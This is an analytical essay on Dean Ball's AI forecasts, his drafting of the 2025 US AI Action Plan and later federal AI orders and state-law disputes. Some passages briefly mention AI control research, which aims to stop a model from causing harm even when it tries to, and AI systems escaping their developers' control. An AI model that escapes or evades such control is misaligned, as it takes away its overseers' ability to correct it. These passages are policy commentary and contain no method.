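Ball thinks government should act early, rather than wait, when a threat is well defined. His clearest example is quantum computing. There is something close to mathematical proof that a powerful enough quantum computer would break existing encryption, so he thinks the government has been sensible to promote new encryption standards in advance. He would treat biosecurity and cybersecurity similarly, though those threats are more diffuse.

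He also favoured measures that would be useful in almost any future, including research into what happens inside models, legal protection for whistleblowers, checks on who buys large amounts of computing power, and a duty for developers to publish how they measure and reduce serious risks. Lawsuits would make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. He preferred supervision by several private bodies, licensed and audited by the government, to a central regulator. He also borrowed an idea from banking, where an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention" to warn about a practice that breaks no rule but could get out of hand. Ball said he was only about 65 to 70 percent happy with this design.

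Ball applied this principle to two California bills. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models. Ball attacked it within a day of seeing the text. He thought its liability rules were premature, and he disliked that it identified dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. The early version would also have created an oversight body of the kind he feared. After later amendments, he saw a plausible case for the bill, but he was still moderately opposed when the governor vetoed it.

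In 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to document how they assess and address catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. He gave several reasons for the change. The reasoning models, which appeared within about a month of the final amendments to SB 1047, had persuaded him that capabilities were advancing quickly. He and the people behind the first bill had also come to understand one another better. SB 53 was less controversial, and Wiblin thought it did somewhat less. He still disliked its computation threshold and, according to Wiblin's summary, would rather identify companies by their research spending, which they already track for tax purposes.

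So Ball's view of the technology affected his view of regulation. He went from opposing one modest law to supporting another, which took both new evidence about models and a different bill.

### What waiting could lock in

Wiblin raised two objections to waiting. First, institutions take time to build, so a government that waits until a danger is visible may not have them ready in time. Second, officials can use their experience with an early law to improve it, and the situation may never become clear in a field that keeps changing. Ball's exceptions partly answer this, because they let the government start on the useful measures now.

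Wiblin's other objection, which is harder for Ball to answer, was that doing nothing also carries risks. He argued that once AI can do all the work, a state will no longer need its citizens as soldiers or workers, and citizens will lose the power to defend their interests. By default, he argued, some mixture of companies, oligarchs and government officials will end up in control and will not accept threats to its position. Ball said he feared this and wanted to preserve liberty, human agency and private property. He did not have all the answers about how to do so, and conceded that the change might be beyond anyone's control.

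Ball's own examples strengthen Wiblin's objection. No legislature planned the agricultural revolution, yet on Ball's account it left most people under the power of landowners for a very long time. If a $50 trillion company would be a disaster, the time to prevent it is presumably before it exists. Ball's case for waiting depends on bad laws being harder to undo than private power. He gave good reasons to think laws are hard to undo, but his suggested check on private power was open models, and he was not certain those were a good idea. Wiblin's reply doesn't show that any particular early law would help, but it does mean caution could favour acting as easily as waiting.

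### AI that speeds up AI research

By early 2026, Ball thought one part of his forecast had come true. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional on 5 February, he wrote that the leading American AI companies had begun automating large parts of their own research. He expected each company's workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand researchers and engineers to the equivalent of hundreds of thousands, most of them software. He declined to argue about whether this would happen because he thought the evidence had largely settled the question.

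Ball was less sure how much automated researchers would matter. He imagined a company where 800 of the 1,000 technical staff look for small improvements in efficiency and 200 explore new approaches. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that human researchers were already finding efficiency gains of something like 400 percent a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would find gains of 4,000 percent. Ball thought that unlikely, because the humans may already be finding most of the available gains. The automated researchers might only double the rate, to 800 percent, or raise it by a fifth, to 480 percent. Their effect on the search for new approaches would depend on how good their ideas were and on whether testing those ideas needed data from the physical world, as training robots probably does. Even so, he expected 2026 to bring faster progress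 than any year before it.

A week later, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he gave a range of forecasts. In his pessimistic case, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In his optimistic case, there would be an intelligence explosion, with superintelligence arriving between a few months and a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. He called both realistic possibilities and thought something in between was most likely.

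He had been more doubtful in September, when he told Wiblin that a shortage of computing power would limit progress for at least five years, that companies had already found many of the easy improvements, and that a fully automated researcher was not especially close. He also said he was very unsure what would happen after that point, so the February essays are a change of emphasis more than a reversal.

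Under the second essay, a commenter from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects an intelligence explosion, estimated that existing AI had sped up research by less than 50 percent overall. The commenter thought full automation was probably still some years away and that the explosion would begin only around then. The commenter was therefore more alarmed than Ball about where AI was heading, but more reserved about how much it had already changed AI research.

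Ball doubted that officials could design good safety standards for automated research, so he did not conclude that the government should set them. He thought laws like SB 53 had left a gap, because developers had to publish their safety plans but no trusted outsider checked whether they followed the plans. He compared this to requiring public companies to report their income without auditors. He thought private expert bodies should be doing the checking within a year or two, with federal oversight. He had some personal interest in the idea. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to one organisation working on AI verification and held a small stake in a start-up selling AI insurance.

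### What had surprised him by June 2026

In June 2026, as he prepared to join OpenAI, Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that not much about AI's development had surprised him. He had expected models with frightening cyber capabilities in late 2025 or early 2026, and biological ones probably soon after, and said he had publicly predicted a lot of this. The arrival of Mythos in April 2026 roughly fits that expectation. *Where We Are Headed* gives no date for dangerous cyber capabilities, though he may have given one elsewhere. Its prediction that AI research could start to become automated around the end of 2025 is easier to check and held up well, at least by the companies' own descriptions of their work.

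Ball had not expected coding agents to become so popular with the public. The US military had also adopted AI faster than he expected, which counts against the pessimism he had expressed to Wiblin nine months earlier.

According to the episode's show notes, a more important surprise was that models simulating the physical world had suddenly learned to keep track of objects that pass out of view. Ball had also cut his estimate of the time needed to give robots dexterous hands to "about eight months". He had argued against a sudden takeover partly because he expected AI to take a long time to gain access to the physical world. Capable robots would weaken that argument, though factories would still have to build them and armies and companies would have to buy them. He still leaned towards expecting AI to improve itself steadily rather than in a sudden jump, but he wanted people to "measure twice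 and cut once".

He had also been clearly wrong at least once, when he predicted that the Chinese company DeepSeek would stop releasing its best model openly by the end of March 2026. He still expected it to stop eventually.

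## How the 2025 AI Action Plan was drafted

Ball started at OSTP in mid-April 2025, about three weeks after writing that machines would soon do most of the thinking and doing in America. According to Ball, the late-April draft of the AI Action Plan was about 75 percent the same as the version the White House published in July. If he is right, most of the plan took shape before the agencies that would carry it out had commented, under a drafter who expected far more from AI than most of his colleagues did.

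Nearly everything publicly known about the drafting comes from interviews Ball gave between August 2025 and June 2026. In August 2026 three unnamed White House officials told the New York Post that he had exaggerated his part in it.

### The first three months

Ball told Statecraft that OSTP got the lead role on the second or third day of the administration. Trump's order gave the job to three officials jointly, so OSTP's lead was presumably an arrangement among them. The order's 180-day deadline fell on 22 July. MeriTalk reported that Ball joined in mid-April, about 12 weeks into that period.

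Ball has said that he personally held the pen "for the vast majority of that process". This can't be true of the whole 180 days, but he may have meant the period when there was a text to edit and agencies to consult, most of which probably fell after mid-April. He did not tell Statecraft who had been writing before he arrived or how much they had written.

The White House had also invited public comments and received slightly more than 10,000. Ball said many were helpful and a few were extremely useful, such as detailed proposals on electricity for data centres, a subject he needed to catch up on. Dairy farmers' groups sent in views he would never have thought of. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he had too few recommendations he felt sure about.

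Producing a draft that close to the final version within a couple of weeks of Ball's arrival seems very fast. OSTP staff may already have written part of it. Ball attributes the speed to having done most of his research for the plan before he joined. He thinks the White House is a poor place to develop ideas, and that people have to bring them in "fully baked". In *Scaling Laws* by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), a podcast Ball recorded with two legal scholars on his last day in government, he said White House staff sometimes have 20 minutes or an hour to think through a complicated question.

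People who have to decide that quickly will mostly rely on what they already believe. So although Ball wrote his 27 March essay as a private citizen, it is a fairly good guide to his thinking when he began writing the plan.

### Clearing the plan in pieces

The White House normally sends a draft policy to every agency with a stake in it for comment. Ball called this process good and necessary, though people in Washington constantly complain about it. He had more freedom with the Action Plan because it contained only recommendations. He said it had no "shalls", so nobody could claim it ordered an agency to do anything.

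He decided not to show everyone the whole text. He didn't want the entire federal government commenting on every part of the strategy, and he worried about objections from a grumpy career official whom nobody in the White House knew. Wider circulation would also have lengthened the process and made a leak more likely.

Ball instead divided the plan by objective. It has three pillars with roughly a dozen objectives in each, and each objective has a paragraph of explanation followed by a list of recommended actions. Ball sent the paragraph and the full list to every agency that the objective named or affected. If an objective on electricity had five recommended actions and only one was for the Energy Department, the department would receive all five, because Ball wanted each agency to see what else belonged to the same objective. It would not receive the passages on exports or military robots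 unless those affected it too. The Commerce Department saw nearly the whole plan because it was responsible for so much of it.

Ball estimated that this amounted to 20 or perhaps 40 simultaneous reviews. He also used AI to simulate them in advance, having it produce the objections an agency was likely to raise so that he could change the text or at least have an answer ready when an official told him something wasn't feasible.

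White House offices received the full text about a month before publication and could comment on any part of it. The agencies also received the full text, at the last minute, but Ball asked them to clear only the passages relevant to them.

He said the two and a half months after late April were spent partly negotiating wording and partly trying to win over each agency's leaders, often by visiting them. By the end, he said, no agency's leaders were surprised by what they were asked to do in the plan.

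In the same interview, Ball complained about memos that reached him with two hours to clear them and a great deal of context left out, which he gave as an example of how the "deep state" gets its way. His own procedure was much more generous, since agencies had weeks and the White House saw everything. But he too decided how much context reviewers would have, partly to reduce interference.

The executive orders that accompanied the plan, including one on AI infrastructure, went through ordinary interagency review. Ball said this review was faster than under Biden and produced much shorter orders, which he credited to a process without pointless obstacles. Executive orders bind agencies, so officials have good reason to fight sentences they dislike. It was much easier for them to let through a sentence in the Action Plan that began with "should". The plan is therefore probably better evidence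 of what its drafter thought, while the orders are better evidence of what the administration as a whole would accept.

### What one drafter could keep

Ball expected AI agents to soon do much of the country's office work. Even if the plan never stated that expectation, it could affect which objectives he chose, how urgent he made them sound and which actions he thought worth an agency's time. An agency reviewing a few paragraphs would mostly check whether it had the money and legal authority for its assigned actions. It had no particular reason to ask how powerful Ball expected AI to become, and it would have trouble noticing an assumption spread across a dozen objectives by reading one of them. Ball settled disagreements between agencies.

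Officials at Commerce and in the White House were best placed to notice a pattern. But Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff rarely looks more than about ten days ahead, and her colleagues probably read the draft mainly for anything that might cause trouble soon.

There were limits on what Ball could do, however. He said the White House personnel office tests whether candidates can predict the president's position on an issue that nobody has discussed with him, and whether they can argue for it. He told Frazier and colleagues that staff have to stay within positions the West Wing has agreed on. He warned against advisers who think they know better than the president and quietly do something slightly different. He described his own skill as working within "very complex political constraints" to find a path that several groups in Trump's coalition could support.

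Any proposal that survived review had to be acceptable to people who expected much less from AI than Ball did. A reviewer could approve better electricity supply for data centres or more AI in the armed forces without having any opinion on AGI.

His estimate of 75 percent is limited evidence, because he gave it from memory and did not say which quarter of the text changed. The figure could be the same even if the reviewers had removed exactly the passages about how far AI might advance.

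### Officials in 2025, and the same officials later

In June 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball gave his fullest explanation of what he had been attempting. He said that when he wrote the plan, Washington was not yet living in the world he expected. He was writing for the officials of 2025, but also trying to imagine the same people in the near future, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled", and then 50%. He hoped they would go back to the plan and find that it now read completely differently. He called this a strange sort of hermeneutics, or textual interpretation.

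The percentages are figurative. The published transcript is machine-generated and comes with a warning about possible errors, so the exact wording may be slightly off, but the show notes summarise the passage the same way.

Ball's example was a passage about data centres. He said the plan "obliquely references" the idea of the military commandeering all the country's data centres during a national crisis and joining them together for some purpose. He compared this idea to those of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI was close and that the state would end up taking charge of it. An official in July 2025 could have read the passage as emergency planning, like that for fuel and shipping, while an official who expected AGI might think of a country pooling its computing power to run the system that decides a war. Ball said the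 language was mundane enough that the idea didn't "jump off the page" for most people.

There are reasons to be careful with this account. Ball gave it eleven months after publication, when models with alarming cyber capabilities had made early warnings look justified, and it lets him take credit for ideas that few readers saw. A few weeks after leaving, he told Statecraft that the plan was a set of concrete actions agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, and he didn't mention a second audience. He also admitted on The Cognitive Revolution that a critic could call the approach "five-dimensional chess", but said he hadn't intended it that way and that it came from the nature of the task.

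However, his comments to Wiblin about open models had already shown his habit of fitting arguments to his audience, before any of this was flattering to him. It would be surprising if he had been less careful to do so in a document that the president was going to present.

The account is probably right about particular passages, like the one on data centres. It is harder to believe of the plan as a whole, partly because of Ball's own criticisms. He thinks the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy, and he would have spent another two months tying it together if he had had the time. He also wishes he had been more explicit that the subject was "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff". Someone rereading the plan in 2026 would have had to supply much of the connecting argument from elsewhere.

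It is also unclear how many people reread it. Ball said that low- and mid-level career civil servants and political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out quite well, but that cabinet secretaries do not necessarily read every strategy document. In his view, when Mythos arrived, the secretaries did not ask what the Action Plan recommended and were instead reinventing some of its ideas for themselves, such as using CAISI to build technical competence inside the government. If so, senior officials did become more worried about AI, as he had expected, but did not go back to the text he had prepared for them.

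The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) described the plan as a set of near-term goals that the government could conceivably carry out, and said that it "was not an exercise in vague future modelling". That description would be fair whether the plan's author had deliberately kept his forecasts out of view or the plan had never contained many.

### Why it said little about governance

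Ball also regretted that the plan contained relatively little on AI governance, which he had mostly worked on before he joined the administration and returned to afterwards. He gave two reasons. One was a "tough Overton window within the admin at the time", meaning that colleagues would consider only a narrow range of ideas on the subject. The other was that he thought governance ideally belonged in legislation, and the plan could include only what the executive branch could do without new laws.

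The plan was limited to executive action, so it did not propose, for example, a federal law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. The omission that seemed to bother him most had another cause. He said he could have included more explicit material telling officials that things would get scary at some point, and how not to panic when they did. This would not have required a new law. He must have left it out because his colleagues would not accept it or because he thought they wouldn't, unless he ran out of time, as he did with some other sections.

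Ball said that his reasoning "would've been" along these lines, so he may have been reconstructing it. This account also differs in tone from what he told Statecraft in 2025. He was then very pleased with his argument, made after the 2024 election, that the Trump administration might be a better home for concerns about AI safety than a Democratic one. He said Republicans were primed to think about keeping human control over AI, and that he had watched prominent ones do it. Both accounts could be true if Republicans were open to the idea in conversation but the White House was unwilling to publish it.

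It is also unclear what Ball's colleagues would not entertain in 2025. They may have doubted that AI would become powerful enough to need such a section. They may equally have disliked "governance", whatever they expected from AI, because they associated it with Biden's policies or with the technology companies that many conservatives distrust. Ball's phrase fits all of these explanations, so it is good evidence that he thought he could not write freely about risk, but weaker evidence of why.

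Ball told Frazier and colleagues that relatively prominent conservatives had called the plan's opening section utopian because it mentioned using AI to read ancient scrolls that scholars had thought unreadable. He replied that this had happened about 18 months earlier, and that one of the people who did it now worked for the administration. He also said that some people still took "AI" to mean mainly the algorithms that choose what users see on social media. Such scepticism would have given the plan's drafters good reason to leave out superintelligence.

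### Whether Ball exaggerated his part

The New York Post's report appeared in August 2026, a few weeks after Ball started at OpenAI. According to SmarterX, a company that publishes research and podcasts on AI in business, three officials told the Post that Ball had exaggerated his role in the Action Plan. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, and one of them called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". Ball responded to the report with jokes.

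The officials had a reason to belittle Ball. Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power* includes the Post's opening sentence, in which White House officials warn that OpenAI had put its relationship with the government at risk by hiring him. By then he had been criticising the administration for months, and Sacks had publicly questioned his motives. The officials also spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check whether they worked on the plan or saw any drafts.

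Ball has an interest too, since his reputation rests partly on having written the plan. But he made the central claim long before the feud. On 11 August 2025, his last day in the job, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that Kratsios had asked him to join the administration and "lead the drafting of America's AI Action Plan". The post thanked Kratsios by name, and Ball told Frazier and colleagues much the same thing that day. It would have been odd to risk a false claim about his boss in front of all his colleagues. No known 2025 statement by Kratsios confirms or corrects the claim, though a director would be unlikely to correct a friendly farewell even if it overstated things a little.

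Other descriptions agree with Ball, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because reporters could have picked them up from him or from one another. MeriTalk wrote when he left that he had "played a large role" in developing the plan. Statecraft's interviewer, who had been on a trivia team with him, called him its "organizing author". In July 2026, Axios still described him as an architect of the plan in an article about officials' attacks on him.

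He shared credit for the plan, whose official authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Sacks, lists co-authoring the plan among his main visible contributions as czar. A principal can be an author by deciding what a document will say while someone else writes the sentences.

Some of what the officials said fits Ball's own account. He was not high in the hierarchy, and told Statecraft that he had at first expected to need a promotion to special assistant to the president, the lowest of the three ranks of presidential assistant. Some of his ideas did not make it into the plan. He had to leave out agriculture, most of what he would have written on governance, and detailed studies of how hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs could use AI. The plan also omits the worldwide licensing rule he preferred for AI chips, because the Commerce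 Department writes its own export rules. His story about writing for officials who weren't yet ready also implies that the officials at the time would not have accepted some of his beliefs.

Ball probably wrote most of the text, and the officials don't directly deny it in the remarks SmarterX reports. He may well have overstated how much of the content he decided, or he may have had a closer view of the drafting than anyone else. If the government ever releases drafts with the reviewers' changes marked, they would show which of his ideas others removed.

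### His reasons for leaving

Ball wrote in the Hyperdimensional post that he was not leaving over a policy disagreement and that nobody had pushed or pressured him out. The main reason he gave was that he doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan day to day. His other reasons were that he thought he could do more for the plan as a writer outside government, and that he and his wife were expecting their first child in the coming months.

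He was blunter on the podcast that day, saying he might do a B-plus job of implementing the plan and that this wasn't good enough for the White House. He also said the politics of AI on the right were in "an interesting state of flux", and that he had heard many of the arguments in private and wanted to influence them. He said a White House staffer can't try out ideas in public without causing incidents and probably losing the job.

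A farewell post by itself would not prove much, because people who leave the White House on good terms usually say kind things about it. Ball's comments from June 2026 are better evidence, because he was criticising the administration openly and had little reason to be polite. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned if he had still been there when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, a decision he called one of his red flags. He did not claim that anything in 2025 had brought him close to resigning. His wish to speak more freely suggests that he found the limits on staff tiresome, but he told Frazier and colleagues that any White House would have such limits, and should.

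## What the Action Plan says and leaves out

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Ball helped write before he left, does not mention "AGI", "superintelligence" or AI agents. In March 2025, Ball had told readers to think about agents instead of chatbots. The plan has 23 pages, 30 objectives and 103 recommended actions, none of which includes a forecast of when AI might match people at their work.

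### What a word search turns up

"Transformative" appears four times in the Action Plan. The first is in the opening quotation from Trump, where he counts AI among the "transformative technologies" that could "reshape the global balance of power". This is the closest the document comes to the transformative view, though Trump was talking about several technologies and their potential. The other three uses are milder, and an official who expected only better software could have written any of them. They appear in goals for the country to lead in applying AI creatively, discover new approaches in AI research and make better use of AI in government offices.

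"General" also appears four times, two of them irrelevant (the General Services Administration and "general education"). In a passage on infrastructure, the drafters put AI alongside "general-purpose technologies of the past", a phrase economists use for things like steam power and electricity, which fits the ordinary-technology view. In the objective on science, they wrote that "increasingly powerful general-purpose models" show promise in proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, which only hints at AI doing some of the science itself.

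A word search can miss ideas that the drafters put in other terms. The introduction promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", but the next page says that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it, much as Vance had said in Paris.

The body of the plan expresses less certainty that AI will only complement workers. It includes money for the rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI, and experiments to deal with changes in entry-level work. A new research hub at the Labor Department would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", which would be unnecessary for anyone certain that AI would only complement workers. Ball had worried in March that managers would stop hiring juniors, so these passages may be his, but by 2025 many people who expected nothing like superintelligence had the same worry.

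### Sorting the 103 actions

One way to look for either view is to ask, of each action, which expectation about AI gives the stronger reason for it.

| Which expectation gives the stronger reason | Actions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI soon becomes very powerful | 16 | Testing frontier models for security risks, interpretability and control research, biosecurity, high-security data centres, labour-market monitoring, intelligence on foreign frontier projects, emergency access to computing |
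| AI is an ordinary technology in a race | 35 | Deregulation, speech and bias rules, open models, adoption by business, government and the armed forces, basic AI training, manufacturing, deepfakes in court, export promotion, diplomacy against Chinese influence |
| About the same either way | 52 | Permits, electricity, chip factories, skilled trades, cybersecurity, scientific data and laboratories, general work on evaluation, retraining, chip export controls |

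The boundaries between the rows are a matter of judgement. Permits for data centres look like industrial policy, and moving the eleven actions on permits and the electricity grid into the second row would raise its total to 46. They are in the third row because someone who expected AGI would want data centres at least as much as someone who expected AI to be only a useful business tool. Ball would probably object to putting adoption in the second row, since he thought the big changes would come through adoption.

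Someone who expects enormous change could accept almost everything in the second row but would think it insufficient. The sixteen actions in the first row are harder, though not impossible, to explain if AI stays about as capable as it was in 2025. The sixteen include one duplicate, the action on building national-security evaluations, which appears word for word under both frontier models and biosecurity. This fits Ball's complaint that he had no time to tie the plan together.

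The four actions on frontier models are the clearest of the sixteen. According to the Action Plan, the most powerful systems might soon create new dangers for national security, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan calls for CAISI to test these systems with the companies that build them, and for agencies to hire leading AI researchers to help. It justifies this by the AI race, arguing that because America leads, the dangers in its own models show what its adversaries will soon have. Even an official who found talk of AGI harmful could sign a plan that made this argument. Kratsios signed it, and six months later he complained to Congress that the evaluation of a few frontier models got too much emphasis.

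The other actions in this group have similar justifications. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output, and the Action Plan justifies funding it on the grounds that the armed forces cannot safely rely on systems they cannot predict. The plan also lists "AI control systems" without defining the term. Safety researchers usually use "AI control" to mean preventing a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to. A reader without that background would probably think of something like an off switch or a dashboard.

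The Action Plan's biosecurity section addresses the risk that malicious people might use a capable AI model to help them order the parts of a pathogen from companies that make DNA to order. The plan calls for every institution with federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer, and for the government to enforce this instead of accepting assurances. It also calls for military and intelligence data centres that can withstand the most capable foreign states, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". That phrase is the plan's most direct statement about where AI is going, and it describes only a possibility.

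In all of this the danger comes from a hostile state, a criminal or an unreliable product. The plan doesn't mention AI systems that escape their developers' control, or AI research that speeds itself up. It also doesn't recommend what the government should do if a test finds something alarming, or specify whether CAISI should test models before or after release. Ball's missing advice on how not to panic would have belonged here. Officials fought over these questions in 2026.

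### The passage about data centres

The passage that Ball later linked to a military takeover of data centres is almost certainly an action on page 12, under the objective on AI in the Defense Department. It calls for agreements with cloud providers, "operators of computing infrastructure" and other companies that would give the department "priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency", so that it could fully use those resources in a major conflict.

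A procurement official reading the plan in July 2025 could take its proposal for priority access to computing in an emergency as ordinary contingency planning. The Pentagon already has similar arrangements in other industries. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, for instance, airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and in return can compete for the government's peacetime business. Armed forces that run their logistics and image analysis on rented servers will need more of them in a war, when banks and hospitals may also be short of capacity. A contract signed in advance settles whose work goes first, on which machines and at what price. The neighbouring actions encourage this reading, since they cover staff skills, a test site for autonomous systems, automating office procedures and AI courses at military colleges. Like the computing contracts, these would be worth doing even if AI never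 improved again.

If AI agents can do the work of analysts, programmers and weapons engineers within a few years, the number a country can use will depend on how much computing power it can gather, because every agent needs some share of a data centre to run. With twice as many chips, a country could have roughly twice as many agents looking for holes in an enemy's networks. A government at war would then want every chip it could get, and a contract for a few server halls would be nearly useless. The passage allows for this, since it sets no limit on how much computing the military could claim and is not restricted to companies that already work for the Pentagon.

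But the text does not go as far as Ball's description of it. In 2026 he used the word "commandeering" and described stitching the data centres together. The plan calls for agreements, which would take effect only if companies signed them. It includes no action on joining distant data centres to run or train one system, which is technically difficult. It also does not specify who would declare the emergency, how long the military's priority would last or whose AI models would run on the machines. Anyone seriously preparing to pool the nation's computing power would have to settle all of this.

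Such preparations might be secret. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that officials were carrying out some of the plan's military items in classified settings. He mentioned this passage as an example of that kind of item but said he was not claiming anyone had implemented it.

Ball also pointed out that the government could get access to the same machines through the Defense Production Act. A president who found that advanced AI hardware was scarce and essential to national security could require its operators to serve the government first, at a market price. In principle the government's needs could crowd out every other customer, but Ball doubted that this would happen, partly because he could not see where the government would find the money. If he is right about the law, the president can already demand more than the plan recommends, and the main advantage of the agreements would be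 that both sides know the terms beforehand.

In the summer of 2025, a widely read blogger who fears advanced AI far more than most officials do quoted this action in full and praised it as sensible planning for emergencies, without mentioning a military takeover. If he missed that idea, an ordinary official probably could not have found it in the text either. Ball knows what he had in mind when he wrote the action, and he may well have been thinking of Aschenbrenner. But the procurement reading needs fewer assumptions, and without Ball's later remark there would be little reason to prefer the other reading.

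### How readers took the plan in 2025

On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described it as a policy for achieving and keeping American supremacy in the race with China. Most readers interpreted it similarly and argued about whether the race was a good idea or whether the administration was equipped to compete.

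Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes several objections to the plan. Sorelle Friedler thought that rules on ideological bias would interfere with companies' decisions about speech. Ivan Lopez objected to a "try-first" culture in medicine, citing a review that found only 5 percent of studies of large language models used real patient-care data. Cameron Kerry warned that selling American AI abroad as an all-or-nothing package could make allies more anxious about depending on it. Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee pointed out that the plan never mentions copyright, although Trump said at the launch that paying for everything used in training was "not doable".

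None of these objections depends on how powerful AI will become. Two others are indirectly relevant to that question. Raj Korpan wrote that the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 active grants at the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies it was relying on to carry out the plan. Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could recruit leading AI researchers after the administration had purged federal workers and demoralised those who stayed. A government that expected AI to match human experts within a few years would presumably protect the people who could evaluate it. The cuts are therefore evidence that the transformative view had little influence beyond the plan's drafters, but only weak evidence, because the officials who made the cuts were mostly not the ones who made AI policy.

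Landry Signé's objection, also in the Brookings collection, was closest to the one Ball later made himself. Signé thought the plan paid too little attention to governance, particularly to the "pacing problem", in which law falls far behind a fast-moving technology. He proposed "agile governance", where regulators experiment and adjust as they learn. This approach does not require a belief in AGI, but it becomes more urgent the faster AI improves.

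People worried about advanced AI were more pleased with the plan than one might expect. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, called it "a broadly accelerationist document framed in terms of beating China" but also extremely sophisticated, with prudent investments in evaluation, security and interpretability. He said Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, had endorsed it on the show. Labenz also noted that the presidential term ends in January 2029, around when many forecasters expect AGI.

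Daniel Eth, who works on AI governance, praised parts of the Action Plan but was disappointed that it did not mention AGI. Harlan Stewart, who campaigns on the risks of AI, thought it did not take seriously the threat of what Sacks had once called a "potential successor species". In August 2025, however, Sacks thought AGI was overhyped.

The blogger who had praised the data-centre passage also concluded that the plan was doing its best to prepare the country for AGI and its risks without saying so. He reached this conclusion nearly a year before Ball described writing for officials who would later become more AGI-pilled, so Ball did not invent that interpretation after the fact. But it is not wholly independent of Ball, who had been publishing his expectations since 2024. A reader who knew them would look for them in anything he drafted.

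Such different people could approve of the plan because it stops well short of the point where caution would start to cost speed.

### Three signatures on one text

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan's introduction. Within about two months of publication, Sacks had dismissed the doomers' predictions and Ball had made his own forecast of superintelligence. The plan is consistent with both men's views.

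There is a limit to what a close reading of the Action Plan can reveal about its signatories. One would expect "AGI" to be absent if they thought the idea was a fantasy, but also if they took it seriously and thought that Congress, allied governments or their own voters would not. The omission is about as likely in either case, so it does not help decide between them. We know it would mislead readers about Ball's views, because he has told us what he believed. No comparable record exists for Rubio.

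The officials' remarks at the launch are little evidence of how transformative they expected near-term AI to be, because someone with any forecast could hold the same aims and worries. In the White House (2025) press release, Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" and said the world should continue to run on American technology. Sacks said the country had to put its workers at the centre and avoid "Orwellian uses of AI".

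The plan is better evidence of what the three men were willing to publish under their names. In July 2025 that included statements that nobody fully understands how frontier models work and that such models might soon help people make weapons. The text shows that the administration did not regard all such concerns as hysteria, although Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI a month later might suggest otherwise.

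### The Genesis Mission order

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order Trump signed on 24 November 2025, used much grander language. It called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". People who expect AGI often make the same comparison because they imagine a government racing to build one decisive machine before its enemies do.

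Under the instructions that follow, the energy secretary was to build the programme's data and computing platform and train AI models for particular scientific fields. Within 60 days he was to list at least 20 challenges in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and within 270 days he was to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The instructions do not include building a general system that could do any intellectual job. In Ball's terms, this is closer to more AlphaFolds than to general superintelligence.

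The order contains things missing from the Action Plan. Trump wanted AI agents that would "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows", and he asked for a review of robotic laboratories that could carry out experiments under an AI's direction. Ball had argued that discovery would come late because somebody has to run the experiments, and these laboratories are meant to address that obstacle. Officials could want them because they expect AI to become a scientist or because they want faster materials testing.

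Funding is a better guide to the urgency of the Genesis order than the comparison with the atomic bomb. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times in the order, so officials were to carry out those provisions only if Congress had provided the funds. Scientific American pointed out that Trump had set no defined budget for Genesis, at a time when federal agencies had made massive cuts to research grants. The largest forecast, a goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, is not in the order. Lindsay McKenzie (2025), a science policy reporter, took it from an Energy Department press release, which has less legal force, and Kratsios later described the goal to Congress.

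### State laws and the March 2026 framework

Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In it, he declared that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution" and are racing adversaries for supremacy in it. Someone who expects AGI and someone who compares AI to the internet of 1995 would both agree that most of the change is still to come.

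The practical provisions targeted state AI laws. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the commerce secretary to identify the most onerous ones, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had passed them. He cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results. He did not name California's SB 53 or any other law on catastrophic risk.

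He did, however, tell the commerce secretary to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, which could include safety-reporting laws. Officials who support the order could still disagree about AI, since one might want a single national standard because he thinks AI is harmless and another because he thinks it is too dangerous to leave to fifty legislatures.

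Trump also asked Sacks and Kratsios to prepare a recommendation for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The White House published the resulting framework on 20 March 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026), it had more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections, and the proposed limits on the states were among the parts that drew the most attention.

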